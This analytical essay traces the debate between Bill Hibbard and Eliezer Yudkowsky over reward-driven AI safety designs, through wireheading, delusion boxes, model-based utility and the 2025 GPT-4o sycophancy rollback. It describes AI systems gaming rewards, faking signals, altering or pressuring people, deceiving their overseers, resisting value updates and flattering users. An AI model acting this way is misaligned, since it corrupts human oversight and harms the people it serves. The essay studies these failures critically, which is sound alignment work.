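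In his example the machine learns from 15 labeled items and later, as a superintelligence, meets 18 new ones.

| Items | Rule the designers meant | Rule the machine might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 3 human smiles | Plus | Plus |
| Training: 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars | Minus | Minus |
| New: 2 human smiles | Plus | Plus |
| New: 3 molecular smileys | Minus | Plus |
| New: 13 animals, boats, galaxies and nanofactories | Minus | Minus |

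Both rules get every training item right. Extra computing power doesn't help choose between them, because the training items contain no information about smileys.

Yudkowsky returned to the example in a 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*, where he added frowns to the training items and gave a sense of how many classification rules are possible. A black-and-white image of four pixels can take 16 forms, and those 16 images can be divided into plus and minus in 65,536 ways. If a teacher labels ten of the images, 64 rules still fit all the labels, and they differ on the other six images. For an image 256 pixels on a side, there are 2 to the power 65,536 possible images, and the number of rules is 2 to the power of that number. To choose among the rules that fit, a learner needs the kind of prior bias that Hibbard's 2004 paper wanted engineers to supply. He could have argued that they would supply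 the right one, but his replies make a different argument.

Hibbard answered on June 15 that RL is a problem statement, not an algorithm. He counted evolution as RL, since survival reinforces mutations, and science too, since successful predictions reinforce theories. He therefore argued that a fault in one kind of neural network proves nothing about RL in general. He believed that human brains solve the same problem by methods nobody yet understands, and that people agree about categories well enough to understand each other. They agree very clearly that a molecular smiley is not a human. Hibbard concluded that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn that consensus if it were rewarded for agreeing with humans' classifications.

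Hibbard was sharper on his own web page. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason" and noted that even a simple network could learn to distinguish smileys from human faces. This would require someone to think of including smileys in the training data. The same reply describes RL as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. On that description, greater intelligence improves the means without changing the motives, which is very nearly Yudkowsky's argument.

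The charge of contradictory assumptions therefore fails, because the machine in the smiley example can tell human smiles from smiley faces, but its reward counts both as smiles. This objection seems to me logically decisive against the 2001 design, even if it doesn't show that such a failure is probable. Nothing the machine later learns about people's intentions can change a recognizer that engineers have fixed. It is harder to judge whether the objection also defeats the 2004 design.

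### Tiny speakers and the circular recognizer

In the June 12 message, Yudkowsky applied the same objection to the two-layer design. He argued that the extra layer only moved the problem from smiles to agreement. The first layer earns its reward from human agreement, which tiny molecular speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" could supply, just as smileys could supply the smiles.

That argument overlooks that people can correct the recognizer in the 2004 design after the machine is running. When the first molecular smiley appeared, they would say that it was not a happy human, and the recognition layer would lose reward for counting it. This matters in a case from *Magical Categories*, that of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long dispute. Yudkowsky argued that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could never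 teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece had lived in that condition. A frozen recognizer cannot learn the answer, but one that keeps learning can take in what people say about the new case. Hibbard's design also counts agreement only from those it already recognizes as human, so a loudspeaker's chirping would at first earn no reward.

The problem is that the design is circular. If the recognizer starts out right, people's objections keep it from counting the speakers as human. If it ever does count them, the speakers help decide who is human, and they can outnumber everyone else. Each state sustains itself, so the design is safe only if nothing pushes the machine from the first state to the second.

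The behavior layer has an incentive to get speakers counted as happy humans. Suppose it receives one point a year for each happy human, and there are ten of them. A million speakers that came to count as happy humans would bring a million points a year. Even if the change took ten years and the discount rate were only 0.5, the first year of those points would be worth about 977 points today, compared with ten for keeping the real people happy this year. Hibbard's rule of giving heavy weight to the future strengthens this incentive. The recognition layer produces only criteria, but the behavior layer can build the speakers, and it can also deceive, pressure or replace the people whose objections keep speakers from being counted.

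Hibbard's six conditions help only a little. Averaging people's happiness removes the gain from numbers alone, but speakers that always register as perfectly happy would still raise the average. Accurate, constantly updated recognition would settle the matter, but Yudkowsky doubted the design could deliver it. He did not engage much with the list of conditions. He called it rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, and suggested replacing "recognize as accurately as any human" with "classify in the same way humans do". Hibbard accepted the new wording.

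Neither man showed what such a machine would do. Yudkowsky gave no model of the two layers, and Hibbard had specified neither the first list of humans nor a learning algorithm. Hibbard's point about consensus makes it plausible that a machine could learn human categories, but it gives no reason to think the machine would not interfere with the people who define them. Hibbard admitted this gap in 2012.

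### The dispute in print

Yudkowsky had promised a footnote citing the 2004 paper and saying that the proposal had changed. His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), still included the 2001 quotation. Its note refers readers to both men's replies and describes the two-layer system in a sentence, but it doesn't name the 2004 paper or say that it replaced the quoted proposal. A version of the chapter that circulated online does both. In the 2006 emails, Yudkowsky had said that he would be "rightly offended" if a critic implied that *Creating Friendly AI*, an earlier work whose ideas he had abandoned, was still his approach. The printed note falls short of that standard because readers would probably think the two layers were part of the 2001 plan.

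*Magical Categories* quotes the 2001 column again and calls its mistake the "fallacy of magical categories", which is to expect a simple word, such as "happiness", to convey everything the designer wants from the machine. Yudkowsky argued that people don't notice how much their own values determine what they count as belonging to such a category. It seems obvious to Hibbard that a molecular smiley isn't a smile because he knows what he wants the machine to do. Someone sorting artworks might count the Mona Lisa's painted smile as a smile.

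The essay also separates two faults that the smiley example combines. Even a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile could wire real faces into permanent smiles and then copy them, because a smile is not happiness. Hibbard at least tried to address this by later defining happiness as life satisfaction, but the essay doesn't discuss that definition. It devotes two sentences to the 2004 design. Yudkowsky wrote that even if the design worked, the machine would mass-produce things that it put in the same category as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make. This repeats the tiny-speaker objection and still rests on the assumption that the recognition layer would accept such things.

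Richard Loosemore of Wells College took Hibbard's side in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), a paper for another AAAI symposium. He found it incoherent to imagine a machine that is too intelligent to stop but treats smiley faces as proof of human happiness. He proposed "checking code" that compares the machine's motivation code with what its programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had written that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with the code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before consulting them. It's a good question, because a rule about what to do first is different from a quantity to maximize. But the rule works only if the machine applies it to every step that could influence the programmers' answer, and someone still has to define those steps.

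Loosemore's broader argument is weaker. He held that the doomsday scenarios assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which a machine never doubts its own conclusions even though it knows that its reasoning can go wrong. He thought such a machine would detect the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. But this kind of doubt applies to beliefs, not rewards, so a machine can know that its programmers meant something else and still earn its reward from smileys. Loosemore's preferred design, in which very many weak constraints jointly shape behavior, is also quite unlike Hibbard's, in which human happiness alone rewards action.

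The argument resumed years later on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter called the smiley example a strawman because Hibbard had proposed training a system to recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language, not just to detect smiles. The complaint is partly right, since Yudkowsky's chapter quotes the full proposal but then discusses a network trained only on faces. It doesn't apply to the 2003 mannequin example, because a mannequin can have a voice and body language too.

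Other commenters disagreed about what Yudkowsky had predicted. One defended him by arguing that a powerful AI would understand human values but not act on them. Another replied that *Magical Categories* instead argues that the real problem is communicating categories like "good", which training data can't fully convey. That claim looks weaker if machines turn out to learn such categories well from examples. The same commenter noted that the essay had mocked the idea of learning chess by running a neural network over winning and losing games, which is roughly how DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned from playing itself. The defender answered that such systems needed more than a plain classifier, and that understanding ordinary human concepts well still falls short of knowing what people would want on reflection.

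Chatbot developers now use something close to Hibbard's recognition layer. They train a reward model on people's judgments of which answers are better, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized harder against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users. OpenAI (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The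 company's standard tests and trials with a small number of users had both looked good. The reward favored pleasing answers over helpful ones even though the approval came from real people rather than molecular speakers.

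## The error Hibbard admitted in 2012 and the designs that followed

Hibbard gave up his safety proposal in September 2012. In a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he conceded that a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. The admission covers the 2001 column, the 2004 paper and the 2008 social contract, which he treated as versions of one idea.

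Suppose a man wants close friends, better health and work that matters to him. The machine could spend years helping him get them, or it could alter his brain once so that a chair and a window satisfy him completely. He would then sincerely say that his life is good, and his neighbors, whom the machine has also altered, would agree. The recognition layer would correctly recognize him as human and satisfied, and the behavior layer would receive its full reward. All six conditions that Hibbard put to Yudkowsky in 2006 can hold while this happens. As with the tiny speakers, placing heavy weight on the future only gives the machine more reason to alter people's brains.

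Hibbard called this an example of a general problem with RL. He credited Marcus Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* and Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value* with describing it. The environment in Hibbard's design includes people, and Dewey argued that an RL agent will change its environment in whatever way brings reward, whether or not this achieves what its designers wanted.

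In the note, Hibbard still considered the smiley-face objection mistaken, but called it "now moot" because the design fails anyway. That is fair for molecular smileys. But Yudkowsky's first example in 2003 was a euphoria drug, which alters people, and Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind would know better. The note doesn't mention this example, though it is close to the fault Hibbard admitted nine years later.

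In April 2012, in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard told Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the SIAI, that Muehlhauser was too pessimistic about machines learning human values. He pointed out that people are good at learning what those close to them value. Hibbard did not withdraw this view in the September note, and he didn't need to, because a machine can know exactly what people value and still gain by changing it.

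### The delusion box

By then Hibbard had published a remedy for a related failure, in which the agent tampers with its own observations instead of changing the world. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) uses a standard mathematical framework in which an agent acts and receives an observation at each time step. A utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible history of actions and observations, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected discounted total utility. For an RL agent, each observation includes a reward, and the utility of a history is the latest reward.

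Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gave such agents a "delusion box", which sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent programs the box with a rule that turns each real observation into the one it receives, so it can choose a rule that gives the maximum reward of 1 whatever happens outside. This is self-delusion, also called wireheading, after rats that neglected eating in order to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centers.

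Whether the agent uses the box depends on P, its estimate of the probability that the box exists, and on r, the average reward it would earn by behaving honestly. Hibbard restates Ring and Orseau's comparison as two bounds:

value of using the box ≥ P

value of not using it ≤ rP + (1 − P)

If the box exists, using it brings a reward of 1, and if it doesn't, the agent gets at worst nothing. That gives the first bound. The second is generous to honesty, since it assumes that an honest agent earns r if the box exists and a perfect 1 if it doesn't. The box is certain to win once P is greater than rP + 1 − P, which rearranges to

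P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest behavior earns 0.8 on average, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. At P = 0.9, using the box is worth at least 0.90 and not using it at most 0.82. At P = 0.8, the bounds are 0.80 and 0.84, so the agent might or might not prefer the box.

The agent can also explore, and if the box exists, exploring pushes P toward 1. Higher honest rewards only delay the result, because even with r at 0.99 the threshold rises only to about 0.99, still below 1. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

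Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion for agents that seek a goal and for agents that earn utility by predicting their next observation. The prediction result is relevant to the 2004 architecture because its vision process earns reward that way. With access to a delusion box, the process could feed itself an image that never changes and predict it perfectly. Hibbard's rule that accuracy may reinforce only internal behavior was meant to prevent dangers of this kind, but it helps only if tampering with the senses counts as external behavior.

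### Computing utility from a model of the world

In Hibbard's remedy, the agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, then computes utility from the states of that model rather than directly from its observations.

Hibbard explains the idea with his dogs. He can't see them but believes they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He cares about their happiness, which he judges using his mental model of the house. Blocking out their barking would not make them happier and would make his model less accurate, so he has a reason not to do it.

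In the mathematical version, the agent picks the program q that best explains its history h, with a preference for short programs. The program has internal states that the agent cannot see, and z stands for one possible history of them. The utility function is then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

where the sum runs over every possible z. If the model puts a probability of 0.9 on contented dogs, worth 1, and 0.1 on miserable dogs, worth 0, the utility is 0.9.

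Hibbard tests this on a tiny world with three true-or-false variables. The agent sees two of them and earns utility when its action matches the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, which serves as a delusion box. The hidden variable copies one visible variable's value from the previous step, so an agent that keeps watching can match it every time. One visible variable has a 1 percent chance of breaking its regular pattern at each step, and an agent that overwrites its observations misses these breaks. By the hundredth step of doing so, its best guess about that variable would be right only about 66 percent of the time. Self-delusion would reduce the agent's utility, so it doesn't use the box.

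On his web page Hibbard wrote that this paper "solves the 'wireheading' problem." The paper itself rightly claims less. It gives two examples and a general reason to expect the same elsewhere, but no proof for a broad class of agents. Its reasoning also depends on the world having some randomness, because an agent with a perfect model of a fully predictable world gains nothing from further observation.

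Another difficulty is that the designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They must describe what they care about, such as the health of a man named John Smith, and hope that the description matches something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepted that the remedy needs an accurate model, but answered that an agent without one has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

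Hibbard cited his own 2008 proposal as a forerunner because its machines learn and constantly relearn to recognize humans and their emotions. The 2004 design fits that description too. Its behavior layer draws on a simulation model, and the design does not require the reward to come straight from a camera. A version without that direct link might have resisted self-delusion, but it would still have had a reason to alter people.

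### A faked picture and an altered person

Suppose a machine is meant to make one woman happy and watches her through a camera. It could delude itself by feeding the camera a picture of her smiling, but a model-based utility function removes the incentive, since she is no happier in an accurate model. The function doesn't remove the incentive to alter her brain so that anything satisfies her. That change is real, so she would be satisfied in an accurate model too, and the machine would count this as success.

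Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a paper for the AGI-12 conference, addresses the second case. It won the Singularity Institute (SIAI) prize for the best AGI safety paper at the conference, as Hibbard reports in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, an annotated list of his writings. He had attacked the institute's guidelines in 2003, and he became a research associate there in the same month as the prize.

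Learning human values takes a powerful AI, but a powerful AI is safe only if it already knows human values. Hibbard's design addresses this problem by splitting the work between two agents. The first-stage agent only observes people and learns a model of the world that includes each person's values. A good model requires some interaction, so "safe, human-level surrogate AI agents" talk with people on its behalf. When the observation period ends, the first-stage agent reports its model.

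Hibbard proves that this agent will report accurately and do nothing else. Its only aim is to find the program that best explains a history that has already ended, so nothing it reports can improve the fit. The proof is sound for the agent as he defines it, but it doesn't cover the surrogates, which act in the world. Hibbard assumes they are safe without explaining how to make them safe.

The second-stage agent acts, using that model to compute its utility function. Its designers give it an explicit list of the living humans, which the 2004 paper never supplied. To evaluate a possible future, the agent has simulations of today's people explore it through an interactive visualization and rate it from 0 to 1. It then averages these ratings, with extra weight on improvements for the least satisfied. Hibbard points out that asking the simulated people in that future how satisfied they are would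 bring the old fault back, because the agent would gain by changing people until they gave high ratings.

For the woman and the camera, the three ways of scoring give these results:

| What the machine does | Reward read from the camera | Model-based utility, rated by her future self | Model-based utility, rated by her present self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps her get the life she wants | High | High | High |
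| Shows the camera a faked smile | High | Low | Low |
| Alters her so that anything satisfies her | High | High | Low, unless she would approve of it now |

The exception in the last cell leaves the decision about altering people to their present judgment, so a woman with severe depression might give a very high rating to a future in which the machine had changed her mood. That seems a reasonable result, but it relies heavily on a simulated person's reaction to a short visit. Hibbard acknowledges that looking at a future is different from living in it, and that human values don't meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function.

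He argues that the agent would nonetheless never cause human extinction, because every sane person would give that future almost the lowest rating. This holds when the visit makes the outcome plain, but a future that looks pleasant during the visit and goes wrong afterward could still get a high rating.

People change and new people are born, so Hibbard suggests that the agent should periodically relearn everyone's values and revise its list of humans. But an agent that acts on people's current values has a reason to stop them from changing their minds, because a later update would give it different goals. An agent that never updates would hold humanity to the values of one moment. Hibbard saw that letting the utility function evolve carried risks, and the 2012 paper leaves the question open. It also offers no proof that the agent avoids all unintended behavior, and no practical way to compute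 what the definitions require.

### What the 2014 book kept

Hibbard's 2014 book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* expands the AGI-12 design and keeps much of the 2004 paper. The machine still learns what people want, because Hibbard still thought no set of rules could adequately describe human values. It still works from a learned model of the world, serves everyone and gives priority to the worst off. Current humans still decide by consensus who counts as human.

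The book replaces the 2004 reward, people's happiness at each moment, with a utility function that evaluates the world at one time from the viewpoint of people at another. It calls the error in the 2004 paper "corrupting the reward generator". The book also reuses two brain studies that Hibbard cited in 2004 as evidence for RL, but here they support the claim that minds have a physical basis and that technology will therefore eventually build them.

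To address the updating problem, the book proposes agents that model themselves as well as the world. Hibbard says that this removes the conflict between following present values and learning future ones, a conflict the researcher Stuart Armstrong calls "motivated value selection". Hibbard also gives up on proving that a real system will behave ethically, and suggests estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it.

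Hibbard's political fear had hardly changed since 2001. In the book, he imagines a corporation called Omniscience that supplies everyone with an electronic companion and uses these companions to learn how people influence one another. Nobody at the company can understand the resulting model of society, so the chief executive tells the machine to maximize profits. Hibbard credits Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of warning about such instructions. He also admits that his own design is "collectivist and intrusive" and goes against his somewhat libertarian instincts, but he thinks competing AI systems would be more dangerous.

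### Russell's book and the campaign for transparency

The computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behavior. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), Hibbard saw this proposal as vindication of his AGI-12 paper, which he said people had largely forgotten.

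The two proposals agree on the objective and on learning from people, but they differ more on uncertainty. Russell wants the machine to remain unsure while it acts, so that it has a reason to accept correction. Hibbard's second-stage agent acts on the single most probable model, although that model does assign probabilities to what people value. The review also concedes that the AGI-12 paper ignored existing research on inferring preferences from behavior, and that its extra weight for dissatisfied people was "a hack". Hibbard strongly agreed with Russell's warning against using AI to engineer human preferences, and wondered how people today would rate a future in which their values had changed.

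The review ends by calling for mandatory standards, above all a requirement that developers disclose how their systems work and what they are for. By then this had become Hibbard's main public cause. His list of writings includes an article in 2015, a petition in 2016 and a submission to the White House the same year. In 2017 he argued that the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for AI research, should cover transparency about the purpose and means of advanced systems. The New York Times and The Guardian rejected an article on the subject in 2023. Transparency would let outsiders see what a machine's owners reward it for, so it addresses the 2004 paper's political worry better than its technical one.

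### Similar designs in 2025

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes a structure much like the two layers in Hibbard's 2004 paper. David Silver is a leading RL researcher at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton cowrote the textbook that Hibbard used in 2004. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable signals in the world. If a user asks for help getting fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward for the agent to pursue. The user's reported satisfaction then adjusts the network, so people keep correcting what counts as success.

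Hibbard's recognition layer has the same role, although it serves all humans and Silver and Sutton's network serves a user. There is no evidence that they took the idea from him. In his 2014 book, Hibbard thanks Sutton among the readers who sent corrections and suggestions, but Silver and Sutton's chapter does not cite Hibbard.

Silver and Sutton argue that this arrangement can correct a bad reward step by step. If an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment."

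Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replied that a capable agent would plan around such a correction as it would any other obstacle. He added that the agent could also fake the signals, for instance by attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker. Silver had suggested in a podcast that a system could respond to people's "distress signals and their happiness signals". Byrnes answered that the agent could score higher by forcing or modifying people to give more happiness signals. Hibbard had admitted this fault in 2012, and Byrnes cites the same paper by Dewey to show that researchers had long known of it.

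Byrnes's reply counts against the proposal as written, because the proposal relies on the satisfaction people report afterward, which is the version Hibbard rejected in the AGI-12 paper. It is less certain how often a real agent would try to alter people. Byrnes explains that training can leave an agent with aims that differ from its reward, much as people avoid an addictive drug they know they would enjoy. Such an agent might never try to alter anyone, but its designers could not count on this.

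OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is evidence from a working product, though of a milder failure. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Hibbard had given much the same advice in 2004. In a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI added that it had released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

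Giving more weight to the long term should reduce flattery that users come to regret. It would not remove the incentive to make users easier to satisfy, for example by making them dependent on the chatbot's approval. OpenAI lists emotional over-reliance among its concerns, but neither account describes GPT-4o trying to change its users to earn better ratings. The training OpenAI describes scores individual responses, which gives a model little reason to plan that far ahead. The episode therefore supports Hibbard's 2004 warning about short-term pleasure much more directly than it supports his 2012 admission.
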